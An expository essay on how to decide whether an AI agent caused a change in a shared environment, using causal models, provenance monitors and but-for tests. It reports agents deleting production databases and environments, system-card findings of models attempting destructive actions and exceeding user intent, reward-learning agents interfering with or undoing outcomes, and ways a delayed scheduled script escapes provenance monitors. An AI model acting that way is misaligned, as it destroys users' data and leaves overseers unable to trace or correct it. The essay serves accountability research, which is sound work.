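# Deciding whether an agent caused a change in an environment that other actors also change

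## Shared environments and causal models

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and other software carries them out. People, services, scheduled jobs and other agents usually change the same files, accounts and databases, so it can be hard to tell what part the agent played in a given change. For example, a file in a shared folder might be absent at 09:00 one morning. An agent working in the folder could have deleted it, and so could a cleanup job that runs every night at 02:00. The file's owner can place a hold, which blocks any deletion, or lift one. An actor is anything that can change the shared environment, so the agent, the job and the owner are all actors. An outcome is a yes-or-no statement about the state of the environment at a given time, in this case that the file is absent at 09:00.

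*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that edit the same test file at the same time. Each agent does its own task correctly, but one version silently replaces the other. The paper notes that repositories, databases and web services are open to everyone who uses them and keep their changes after the agents have finished. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Deletion accounts for 39% of the operations in the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In 10% of the reports that showed when the user noticed, the user found out only later, by which time other actors may have changed the same files.

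### Three questions about one change

Someone who finds the file missing can ask who performed the change, whether the outcome depended on the agent (whether the file would still be there if the agent had left it alone), and whether the agent was a cause of the outcome. The answers often agree, so people confuse the questions, but they can differ. Suppose the agent deletes the file at 01:00, and there is no hold, so the cleanup job would have deleted it at 02:00. The agent performed the deletion, and good provenance (a record of which processes wrote and read which data) would confirm it. The file's absence at 09:00 did not depend on the agent, because the job would have removed the file anyway. Still, most people would call the agent's deletion a cause of the absence, because the file was already gone when the job ran.

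Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) opens with a legal example that has the same structure. Two fires advance on a house, and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Halpern and Pearl write that many juries would consider fire A the actual cause, even if fire B would certainly have destroyed the house otherwise.

People's causal judgments depend heavily on who performed the act. One experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used stories in which a person and an AI system both contribute to a hacking incident, and swapped their roles between versions. When the AI had a medium degree of autonomy, participants attributed more causality and more blame to whichever of the two did the hacking. This is evidence of how people assign causes, but it gives no reason to think that the performer is always the main or only cause.

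A dispute over an outage at Amazon shows the confusion that results when these questions are not kept separate. In December 2025, by the Financial Times's account, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make certain changes, and customers lost the use of one system for 13 hours. The Standard, relaying that account, reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A company spokesperson told Reuters that the event was brief and came from user error (misconfigured access controls), "not AI". The newspaper's story is about who performed the deletion and the company's reply is about a condition that allowed it, so both can be true. "Not AI" would follow only if an outage could have just one cause. Halpern and Pearl allow several causes. If two arsonists each drop a match and the forest burns down only because of both, they count each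 match as a cause. Zhong and colleagues likewise list the language model as a cause in 168 of their 290 reports and the harness (the software that carries out the model's commands) in 218, so at least 96 reports must involve both.

### One occasion and the general run of things

Amazon added in its statement that misconfigured access can lead to incidents with any developer tool, AI-powered or not. That may well be true, but it is a general claim about developer tools and doesn't establish what caused the December outage.

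Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes type causality, which covers general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality, which covers statements about particular events, such as that faulty brakes caused this accident. Writing about agents includes both kinds. Zhong and colleagues begin with the general claim that coding agents regularly misuse their access to files and so cause data corruption, loss and leakage. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports a claim of actual causality. Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, said that on April 24, 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Crane also made a general claim, writing that the story was about an industry that connects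 agents to live systems faster than it builds the safeguards.

An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. In *Pearl on Actual Causation*, Hitchcock (2021) adds that claims about actual causes depend on what actually happened, that people usually make them after the event, and that they bear on moral responsibility and legal liability. A general causal claim doesn't establish what caused a particular outcome, or the reverse. Even if agents often lose files, the cleanup job may have removed a particular missing file, and an agent that has never deleted anything before may have deleted it.

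### The simplest causal model

Answering questions about single events precisely requires a way to work out what would have happened otherwise, which a causal model provides. The model is a set of variables with one equation for each modelled event, giving the event's value in terms of the other variables. According to Halpern and Hitchcock's *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), these "structural equations" seem to go back to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the framework its influential modern form. In 2000 Pearl used it to define actual causation, drawing on the philosopher David Lewis, who had analysed causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause. Halpern and Pearl published new versions of the definition in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015.

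For the missing file, start with a quiet night. The cleanup job is switched off, the owner has placed no hold, and only the agent can make the file disappear. Let A = 1 if the agent deletes the file and 0 if it does not. Let G = 1 if the file is gone at 09:00 and 0 if it is there. These are the modelled variables (the literature calls them endogenous). Whatever leads the agent to delete or not to delete, such as its instructions and the course of its session, goes into a background variable U, which the model takes as given (an exogenous variable). There are two equations:

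A = U

G = A

The context is the values of the background variables, here U = 1. Solving the equations in order gives A = 1 and then G = 1, which is what happened.

Setting A to 0 is an intervention, which means replacing the equation for A with A = 0 and leaving every other equation unchanged. G = A still holds, so G = 0, and the file is there at 09:00. Halpern's paper writes this as (M, u) ⊨ [A ← 0](G = 0), meaning that in model M and context u, G would be 0 if A were set to 0. On this night, the agent's deletion of the file was therefore a but-for cause, an event without which the outcome would not have occurred.

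| | U | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row of the table shows why the equals sign is misleading. Halpern and Pearl compare it to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left and never the reverse. If someone restores the file from a backup at 08:00, that sets G to 0, but the agent has still deleted the file. The table also shows that an intervention leaves the context unchanged. "If the agent had not deleted the file" is therefore a different supposition from "if nobody had asked the agent to tidy the folder". If the same request had also led the agent to rename a second file, that file would still be renamed with A set to 0, but not if the request were removed.

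Halpern and Hitchcock argue that a model containing causal equations can explain causes without circularity, because the equations describe what would follow from every possible intervention, whatever actually happened. The equation G = A, for example, also holds on a night when the agent deletes nothing. It describes how the folder works in general, and the claim about the missing file follows only when this general knowledge is combined with the context of one particular night.

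The equations must therefore do more than reproduce what happened. Hitchcock gives two conditions for an adequate model. It must yield the values that the variables actually had, and every counterfactual it yields must be true. If the cleanup job is turned back on and the agent deletes the file at 01:00, the small model still yields the actual values, A = 1 and G = 1, and so matches the night's log. But it also yields G = 0 when A is set to 0, which is false because the job would have deleted the file at 02:00. Making the job a variable and including it in the equation for G corrects this counterfactual.

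Deterministic equations seem to fit language models badly, because a model given the same input twice may act differently. Halpern and Pearl deal with chance by putting probabilities on contexts. In the folder example, U then includes the random draw along with the instructions, and that night's draw produced a deletion. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead puts the chance into the agent's own step. It models an agent's run as a chain in which each action is a random draw from the language model, so an intervention on one step yields a distribution of possible outcomes, which one estimates by running the rest of the episode many times. Both approaches keep the essential operation of replacing one equation and leaving the others unchanged.

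### Stating the outcome

G's definition includes a clock time because a file's deletion and its later absence are different facts. "The file was deleted at 01:00" describes an event, and "the file is absent at 09:00" describes a state. If the owner restores the file at 08:00, the first statement is still true but the second is false. The two can also differ in whether they depend on the agent. With the job due at 02:00 and no hold in place, the deletion at 01:00 depended on the agent, but the absence at 09:00 did not, because the job would have deleted the file anyway.

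To test whether an outcome depended on the agent, one asks whether the statement describing it would have been false without the agent. "Deleted at 01:00" is false if the file survives or is deleted at 02:00, while "Absent at 09:00" is false only if the file is there at 09:00. An agent that brought the deletion forward from 02:00 to 01:00 therefore made a difference to the first statement but not to the second. The choice of statement partly determines the answer.

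Halpern and Pearl discuss an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest from catching fire in May, and lightning burns it in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May and there would have been no June fire. Yet Bennett thought it absurd to say the rain caused the forest fire, since the rain only delayed a fire. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the rain is a cause of there being a fire in June, but not of there being a fire at all.

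The owner's hold can have the same causal role as the rain. Suppose the agent does nothing, the job is due at 02:00 every night, and the owner places a hold on Monday evening and lifts it on Tuesday afternoon. The job then deletes the file at 02:00 on Wednesday. Let D be 1 if the file is deleted on Tuesday and 2 if it is deleted on Wednesday. With the hold, D = 2. If the hold is set to "absent", D = 1. The hold is therefore a cause of the deletion at 02:00 on Wednesday. It is not a cause of the file's absence at 09:00 on Wednesday, because the file would be absent then whether D is 1 or 2. An investigator who asks only about Wednesday's deletion will count the owner's attempt to protect the file as a cause.

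Fixing the time also helps when several actors respond to one another. An agent might delete a file, the owner restore it, and the agent delete it again because it is back. With one variable for the agent and one for the file, each would depend on the other, and the standard definitions assume there is no such circular dependence. Halpern and Pearl avoid this by timestamping the events, so that the file at 01:00 and the file at 03:00 are different variables. *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) goes further and argues that causal reasoning about an event is impossible until the event is tied to a point or an interval in time. It also argues that the Halpern–Pearl approach often leaves time implicit, which causes confusion. This criticism has some force, though the folder example shows that naming the variables carefully largely addresses it.

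### Who needs the answer

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines attribution as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents whose actions produced it and to the people or organisations behind them. Attribution for a single agent is mostly a matter of keeping records, but when several agents are involved, incident reviewers may have to reconstruct the causal chain afterwards, and some outcomes have no single point of failure.

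People who write tests for agents have to decide which failures count against the agent. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents on applications whose records change partway through the task. In one test, an agent approving an insurance claim reads the policy limit, the limit changes, and the agent then calculates the payment. The payment may be within the limit the agent read but above the limit in force at approval. To score the agent fairly, the test writers must decide which of the two limits to judge the payment against, and whether a wrong payment was caused by the agent, the change in the record, or both.

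People who write rules about what an agent may bring about also have to decide what counts as causing a change. Many existing rules are lists of forbidden commands, and Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which such a filter failed because it checked the wording of a command and ignored its effect. For example, blocking the standard delete command, rm, doesn't stop a line of Python from removing the same file. A rule against causing a file to be absent would cover every command. But its author would have to decide cases that don't arise with a list of commands, such as whether an agent breaks the rule if it persuades the owner to lift the hold and the 02:00 job then deletes the file.

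## Who performed the change: identities, snapshots and provenance

The author of a change is the actor that performed the operation that altered the state. If an agent persuades a file's owner to lift a hold and a job then deletes the file at 02:00, the job is the author of the deletion. An operation normally has one author, even if it has many causes, and a good record of what happened is enough to identify that author. A but-for test also requires working out what would have happened otherwise.

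The author of a state is the actor whose operation last changed it. If the agent deletes the file at 01:00, the owner restores it at 01:30 and the job deletes it at 02:00, the job is the author of the file's absence at 09:00. If nobody touches the file all night, none of that night's actors is the author of its presence at 09:00, though one of them may have caused it.

There can be several correct answers to who performed a single operation. A delete command runs in a process, the process runs under an account, an agent may have started the process, and a person may have given the agent its task. *SARC* (2026), a design for building governance rules into agent software, requires each entry in an agent's record to distinguish who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it and under whose authority. An entry that reads only "the agent decided X" doesn't show whether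 someone delegated the decision or the agent made it on its own.

### Recorded identities

Logs usually identify actors by account. This is enough if the agent, the owner and the job each have a separate account, but some people give an agent their own credentials. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), every downstream log then shows the agent's actions exactly as it would show the person's. The folder's log would contain "owner deleted file, 01:00" whether the agent or the owner deleted it, and no later analysis of that log could determine which.

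If an agent's credential names both the agent and the person it acts for, a log can show which of them made a change. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that the system checking the credential log both names. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, already supports this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) covers both impersonation, where the agent's token looks like the person's own, and delegation, where an "act" (actor) field can name whoever is acting for the person. With delegation, a folder's log could read "deleted by the agent, session 41, for the owner". But *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, notes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent such relationships across different kinds of token. The agent's name could therefore be lost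 when a request passes from one service to another.

*Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) applies the same idea to a wiki that people and coding agents maintain together. Every log entry must begin with the line "by: person via agent", and each entry gets its own commit (a saved change in the version history). Entries can then show one person working through two agents, or two people working through the same one. So far only Claude Code writes such entries, and use with several agents remains a design. The scheme's weaknesses are that the agent writes the line itself and that the person's name comes from the settings of the version-control software, which may not belong to whoever gave the instruction. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* objects more generally that conventional logs come from the party whose behaviour they are meant to prove. A record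 that another party keeps or signs is better evidence.

The number of organisations with adequate records is uncertain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The paper infers that accountability may be absent in about three quarters of deployments. This overstates the finding, because an organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments would also fall outside the 28%.

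Sometimes the records exist but different parties hold them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. A service under attack can see source accounts and network traffic, but these don't identify the model's vendor, the session or the customer behind it. The paper notes that human attackers create the same difficulty, and proposes a protocol that would let a victim ask the vendor to trace an interaction to its origin.

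Without any record of who made a change, one can try to infer the author from the work itself. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) studies pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository), which developers often submit under their own accounts after an agent has written them. At least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human in the dataset disclosed an agent's help in their text. Ghaleb's classifier distinguished agents from people with an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Nearly all of the signal came from the descriptions and commit messages rather than the code. A bare file deletion comes with no description, so this method would hardly help identify who deleted the file.

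### Snapshots before and after a tool call

Another way to find out who made a change is to compare the state before and after each of the agent's actions. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents by rewarding individual steps, which requires knowing which step changed which files. Its agents use a set of tools called Codeflow, which computes a fingerprint of the repository (a short code that changes if the contents change) before and after each tool call. Codeflow then lists the files that differ and assigns every difference to the current action. The method doesn't depend on which command the agent used.

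It depends on nobody else writing during the call. Cui, Zhou and colleagues ensure this by running each agent in an isolated sandbox. They contrast such sandboxes with web pages and graphical interfaces, where remote services and other outside events can alter the state.

Other actors write to the shared folder during the call. Suppose the software takes its first snapshot at 01:59:40, when a file is present. At 01:59:41 the agent starts a set of tests that never touch the file. A cleanup job deletes the file at 02:00:00, the tests finish at 02:00:20, and the second snapshot, at 02:00:21, lacks the file. Comparing the snapshots attributes the deletion to the agent's test run, and the cleanup job appears nowhere in the record. The same two snapshots would have resulted if the tests had deleted the file, so they can't be used to correct the mistake.

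How often this would happen depends on how much of a session the agent spends inside tool calls. Cui, Zhou and colleagues report average times per turn from their training runs. When agents were fixing bugs, a tool call took 1.05 seconds and the model's output took 5.60 seconds, so a write by another actor at a random moment would fall inside a tool call about 16% of the time. When agents were generating whole repositories, the averages were 5.30 and 6.30 seconds, which raises the figure to about 46%. If the software reused each "after" snapshot as the next "before" to save time, it would attribute to the agent every outside write between its first and last snapshots.

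Comparing snapshots from before and after each call can also miss a change the agent caused. The agent's command might start a background process that deletes a file a few seconds after the call returns. If the deletion happens between two calls, the comparison attributes it to nobody.

Systems use version numbers to detect that a record has changed since an agent read it, but a new version number doesn't record who made the change or how important it is. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) describe an agent about to release a dataset that it has read as approved. A routine audit update and a failed validation both raise the version number, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe. Zheng, Long and colleagues also note that a request can time out after the write has gone through. The agent may then report that it changed nothing, so its own account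 can't replace a record from the system it acted on.

### Provenance from the operating system

The operating system handles every process's file reads and writes, so a monitor there can observe the agent and the job separately. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor for Linux, built with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the system's core when chosen events occur. The monitor marks the agent's process with a single bit set to 1 and passes this marker on by four rules.

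Suppose the file already exists, the agent edits it through a script at 01:00, and the cleanup job later examines it with a small helper program.

The process derivation rule gives a new process the marker of the process that started it. The script therefore inherits the agent's marker, and keeps it if it loads a different program. The entity propagation rule passes the marker from a marked process to any file it writes to. The marker belongs to the file, not its name, so it survives renaming.

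Under read-based propagation, an unmarked process that reads data from a marked file acquires the marker. The job's helper does this at 02:00:01, although it has no connection with the agent. Under the last rule, exit-triggered causal aggregation, a process passes its marker to its parent when it ends. The helper ends a second later, so the job acquires the marker too.

| Event | Agent | Script | File | Helper | Job |
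|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00:00 agent starts the script | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 01:00:02 script writes to the file | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 01:00:03 script ends | 1 | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| 02:00:00 job starts the helper | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 02:00:01 helper reads the file | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 02:00:02 helper ends | 1 | – | 1 | – | 1 |

Cui, Gu and colleagues write all four rules as one equation:

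τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

τ(t) is the row of ones and zeros at time t, and C(t) is a table whose only 1 is at the position for the event's source and destination. The symbol ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" replacing multiplication and "or" replacing addition, and ∨ means "or". The destination therefore has a marker after the event if either it or the source had one before, and no event removes a marker.

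To test the monitor, Cui, Gu and colleagues had an agent run a prepared script that wrote and renamed a file, which an independent program then read. All 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two monitor versions and two kinds of processor, produced the expected graph. Langfuse, which records what an agent's own software reports, did not capture the independent program's read. In a separate stress test, Agent-Warden slowed the work by 0.2% to 3.5%. Since every run repeated one scripted scenario, the result shows that the rules work reliably but gives no error rate for ordinary work.

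Some of the monitor's limits matter for the folder. The markers on files are kept in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts and may disappear when it runs short of memory. In the reported test, the delayed reading came tens of seconds after the agent's main work, much less than the hour between 01:00 and 02:00. The monitor also misses some ways of writing, such as through memory-mapped files. It tracks starting, replacing and ending a process, and reading, writing and renaming a file, but not deleting one. If the agent runs a delete command, the graph contains the new process, but these events alone don't show which file the process removed.

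### From the model's output to the action

Agent-Warden's single bit shows that the agent's work reached a process, but not which instruction the work came from. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect each action to the model output that prompted it. Its monitor reads the model's traffic where the agent's software encrypts or decrypts it, and records system events at the same time. It then matches the two by checking whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's response, and whether the response contains the same file names, addresses or commands as the action. For example, all three conditions hold if the model proposes deleting a file and a child process of the agent runs a command to delete that file 200 milliseconds later. A second language model then interprets the matched events. The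 monitor slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

Closeness in time and matching names are circumstantial evidence, so Zheng, Yu and colleagues go too far in claiming that these signals definitively establish causal relationships. The method can also fail when the effect comes late. In an example from *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a malicious script and an entry in the system's schedule. An hour later the scheduler, which does not descend from the agent, runs the script. Both the time window and the restriction to the agent's descendants then exclude the match.

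AgentLoupe gives each new, independent prompt its own number and passes the number through processes, files and network connections. In the scheduler example, the script file keeps the number, and the scheduler's process takes it on when it opens the file. In testing, this linked the later network connection to the request that had produced the script. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, while AgentSight slowed them by 1.7% to 4.5%. Bao and colleagues did not run AgentSight on the scheduler attack, but they reasonably infer from its design that it would fail. They acknowledge that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe's labels are wrong or missing.

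### "Happened before" and possible influence

The paths that these monitors trace are instances of the "happened before" relation, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined in 1978 in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, if a comes earlier than b in the same process, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from a to b. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. In a shared folder, writing a file can count as sending a message and reading it as receiving one.

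The relation can differ from the order of the clock readings. Suppose the agent works on the owner's laptop, which syncs with the folder's server every five minutes. The agent edits the laptop's copy of the file at 01:59, the job on the server deletes the file at 02:00, and the laptop next syncs at 02:03. No message from the laptop reached the server between the edit and the deletion, so the two events are concurrent, and the edit can't have influenced the deletion. This conclusion holds only if the record covers every channel through which word of the edit could have travelled, such as a telephone call from the owner to an administrator.

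In Lamport's paper, a → b means that it is possible for a to affect b, so the relation can rule out an influence but can't establish one. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, links each model call to the tools, decisions and resources that followed, and reports which expected records are missing. It likewise makes no claim that the links are causal in any stronger sense.

### Where provenance and causation differ

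On the night in the table, the helper reads the file only to compute a checksum (a number for detecting later changes), and the job ignores the file's contents and deletes every file without a hold. Let H = 1 if there is a hold and, as before, G = 1 if the file is gone at 09:00. Then G = 1 − H, whether or not the agent edits the file. Yet the graph contains a path from the agent to the job, and everything the job writes for the rest of the night carries the marker, including its log of deletions.

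If the job instead spares any file that contains the word "keep", and the agent's edit removed that word, then the edit is a but-for cause of the file's absence. The graph is the same as before, because every process, read and write is the same. The difference is in what the job does with the file's contents, which an investigator can learn from the job's code but not from the graph.

Provenance can also miss a cause. Suppose that at 01:30 the agent switches the cleanup job off for the night, and the file is still there at 09:00. The job would otherwise have deleted the file, so its presence depends on the agent's action. But the agent wrote only to the system's schedule. The scheduler read the schedule, acquired the marker and started nothing, so no path leads from the agent to the file. Lamport's relation doesn't help either, because it orders events and the deletion never happened.

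A failure to prevent a deletion leaves even less evidence. If the owner asks the agent to place a hold before 02:00 and the agent doesn't, the job deletes the file. The folder's records attribute the deletion to the job and contain no operation by the agent. An investigator arguing that the omission was a cause would have to start from the owner's request.

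## The but-for test, overdetermination and preemption

Provenance can show that an agent deleted a file, but not whether the file would otherwise have survived. The usual test for that is the but-for test, which Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, states for causal models. In model M and context u, an event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if both of these conditions hold:

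(M, u) ⊨ φ

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ, for some value x′ that X could take

The but-for test counts X as a cause if the outcome occurred and would not have occurred for some other value of X. Dyrkolbotn finds it hard to see how the test could be wrong when it does identify a cause. However, it misses some causes.

### The choice of baseline

On the quiet night, the agent could only delete the file or leave it alone, so there was only one alternative to its actual action. An agent with ordinary permissions has many alternatives, and the baseline is the one an investigator compares with the actual action.

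Suppose the owner places a hold on the file every evening unless an agent is looking after the folder. On Monday the owner deploys an agent and places no hold. The agent has permission to delete files and to place holds, and at 01:00 it deletes the file. The cleanup job is due at 02:00.

Let P = 1 if the owner deploys the agent and O = 1 if the owner places a hold. Let A be 0 if the agent does nothing, 1 if it deletes the file and 2 if it places a hold. As before, G = 1 if the file is absent at 09:00. In that night's context a deployed agent deletes the file, so the equations are:

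A = P

O = 1 − P

G = 1 if A = 1, or if A ≠ 2 and O = 0; otherwise G = 0

| | P | A | O | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent does nothing (A ← 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent places a hold (A ← 2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The owner never deploys the agent (P ← 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The deletion made no difference compared with doing nothing, because the job would have removed the file an hour later, but it did make a difference compared with placing a hold, which would have kept the file. The file would also have survived if the owner had never deployed the agent, because the owner would then have placed a hold, but that comparison tests the owner's decision to deploy the agent.

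Under the exact definition, the deletion is a but-for cause because only one alternative has to save the file, and A = 2 (placing a hold) does. If the modeller leaves A = 2 out of the variable's range, the deletion is no longer a but-for cause. But including it means that on a night when the agent does nothing and the job removes the file, the agent's inactivity is a but-for cause of the loss, and of the loss of every other file it could have protected. An investigator can avoid this by naming the baseline in the claim ("the agent deleted the file instead of placing a hold") and choosing it by what the owner asked for. The right comparison is placing a hold if the owner told the agent to protect the file, and leaving the file alone if the owner only wanted a summary of the folder.

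### Side-effect penalties and interference

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, faced the same choice when they tried to discourage unwanted side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the reward at every step, so that the agent received:

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

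Here r is the reward for the task, s_{t+1} is the state after the action, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty.

One natural baseline is the starting state. It works when the agent is the only source of change, but otherwise it attributes other actors' changes to the agent. In a test called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person who eats it. The agent must walk to a goal, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Agents penalized for departing from the starting state took the dish away under two of the three measures of departure, because that state can't be reached once the person has eaten the dish. Agents with no penalty left it alone most of the time.

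An agent that started work in the shared folder at 22:00 would receive a penalty at 02:00 for the job's deletion. It could avoid the penalty by placing a hold that nobody wanted or by switching the job off. Penalizing an agent for changes made by others gives it a reason to prevent those changes, behavior that Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

They next compared the actual state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere, since the job deletes the file in both, but it can produce what they call offsetting. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. Because the vase breaks in the do-nothing comparison, the penalty continued for as long as the vase was intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase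 back on the belt. An agent rewarded for placing a hold would likewise have a reason to lift it before 02:00.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore favoured a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the actual state with the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action, so the agent is penalized once for each change. To catch delayed effects, they also simulated what would happen from both states if the agent stayed idle. An agent that lifts a hold at 23:00 is then penalized at 23:00 for the deletion that follows at 02:00.

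With this baseline, the agents neither interfered nor offset. But the tests used tiny grid worlds, and the researchers supplied a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing. In a real folder, that simulator would have to predict what the owner, the job and every other agent would do.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that earns an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. By their definition, the agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the reward for the current task removed, some policy earns more than the baseline policy (the default, such as doing nothing).

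Their smallest example matches the folder case. The file is present, the job will delete it if the agent does nothing, and the agent can block the job. Half the possible future tasks need the file present and half need it absent. A reward one step later is worth 0.99 of an immediate one. If we leave out the terms both options share, blocking the job is worth 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.995, because the file can still be deleted later if a task needs it gone. Letting the job run is worth 0.5, so the agent blocks the job.

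Krakovna and colleagues then counted a future task only to the extent that it would have been achievable if the agent had followed the baseline policy. Tasks that need the file no longer count, because the job would have deleted it. Blocking the job is now worth 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and letting it run is still worth 0.5, so the agent leaves the job alone. They proved that this filter removes the incentive to interfere in any deterministic environment. In the Sushi test, the agent interfered once per episode without the filter and never with it. When a neural network estimated the values, the rates were 0.64 without the filter and 0.05 with it.

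The 2020 paper also argues against the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent has to open a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A stepwise penalty penalizes the agent when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent does have a reason to close it. In the folder, an agent that had to lift a hold to rename a file would have no reason to put the hold back under the stepwise penalty.

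Replacing the hold and returning the vase to the belt would each undo an earlier effect of the agent's own actions. People want the agent to replace the hold but not to return the vase, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task and lifting the hold was not. That information is in the task, so no choice of baseline can supply it.

Later work applies these comparisons to new kinds of agent. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the same baselines and adopts the stepwise one. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, penalise an action according to how much overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for a conservative baseline action, such as doing nothing.

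OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. In training, a simulated user made conflicting edits, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them. This method needs only a list of the simulated user's edits, which the trainers can keep because they run the simulation, so they don't have to estimate what would have happened without the agent. It covers only one kind of overreach, reverting the user's edits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in agentic coding tasks.

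### Two marks and one sweep

Even with an agreed baseline, the but-for test misses causes when another event was enough for the outcome. Suppose the job marks files at 02:00 instead of deleting them, the agent can mark files too, and a sweep at 03:00 removes anything marked. On this night both mark the file. Let A = 1 if the agent marks it and J = 1 if the job does:

G = A ∨ J

Setting either A or J to 0 leaves G at 1, because the other is still 1. Neither mark is therefore a but-for cause, though setting both to 0 gives G = 0. This is symmetric overdetermination, in which each of two events is sufficient for the outcome and both take effect. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison, so neither is a but-for cause of his death.

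In *Overdetermining Causes* (2003), Jonathan Schaffer argued that each such event is a cause individually, not just the pair together. One reason for this view is that each mark leads to the sweep's removal of the file in the same way as it would if it were the only mark that night. In 1973, Lewis had left symmetric cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them.

### Preemption, early and late

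Now return to a job that deletes files itself. Suppose the agent's delete command first writes a marker saying that the folder is already clean, and then removes the file. The job skips its run if it finds the marker. Let A = 1 if the agent issues the command, R = 1 if the command removes the file, K = 1 if the marker is there and J = 1 if the job runs:

R = A

K = A

J = 1 − K

G = R ∨ J

When A = 1, the marker is there, the job doesn't run and the file is absent. When A is set to 0, there is no marker, so the job runs and the file is absent anyway. The but-for test therefore doesn't identify the agent's command as a cause, although the job did nothing that night. This is early preemption, because the command disables the job before the file disappears.

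Under Lewis's 1973 analysis, the command is a cause in this case. Lewis counted an event as a cause if a chain of dependences leads from it to the outcome, even if the outcome does not depend on it directly. Suppose the command writes the marker but fails to remove the file, so that R is set to 0 while A stays at 1. The job still skips its run, and G = 0. The file's absence therefore depends on the removal, and the removal depends on the command.

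In late preemption there is no marker. The agent deletes the file at 01:00, and the job arrives at 02:00 and finds nothing to delete. Let J = 1 if the job runs and L = 1 if it deletes the file:

R = A

L = 1 if J = 1 and R = 0; otherwise L = 0

G = R ∨ L

| Case | Intervention | Does the job delete the file? | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | A ← 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Early preemption | R ← 0 | No | 0 |
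| Late preemption | A ← 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Late preemption | R ← 0 | Yes | 1 |

Lewis's chain of dependence breaks in the last row. If the agent's removal fails, the job is still on its way and deletes the file, so the file's absence does not depend on any intermediate step after the agent's action.

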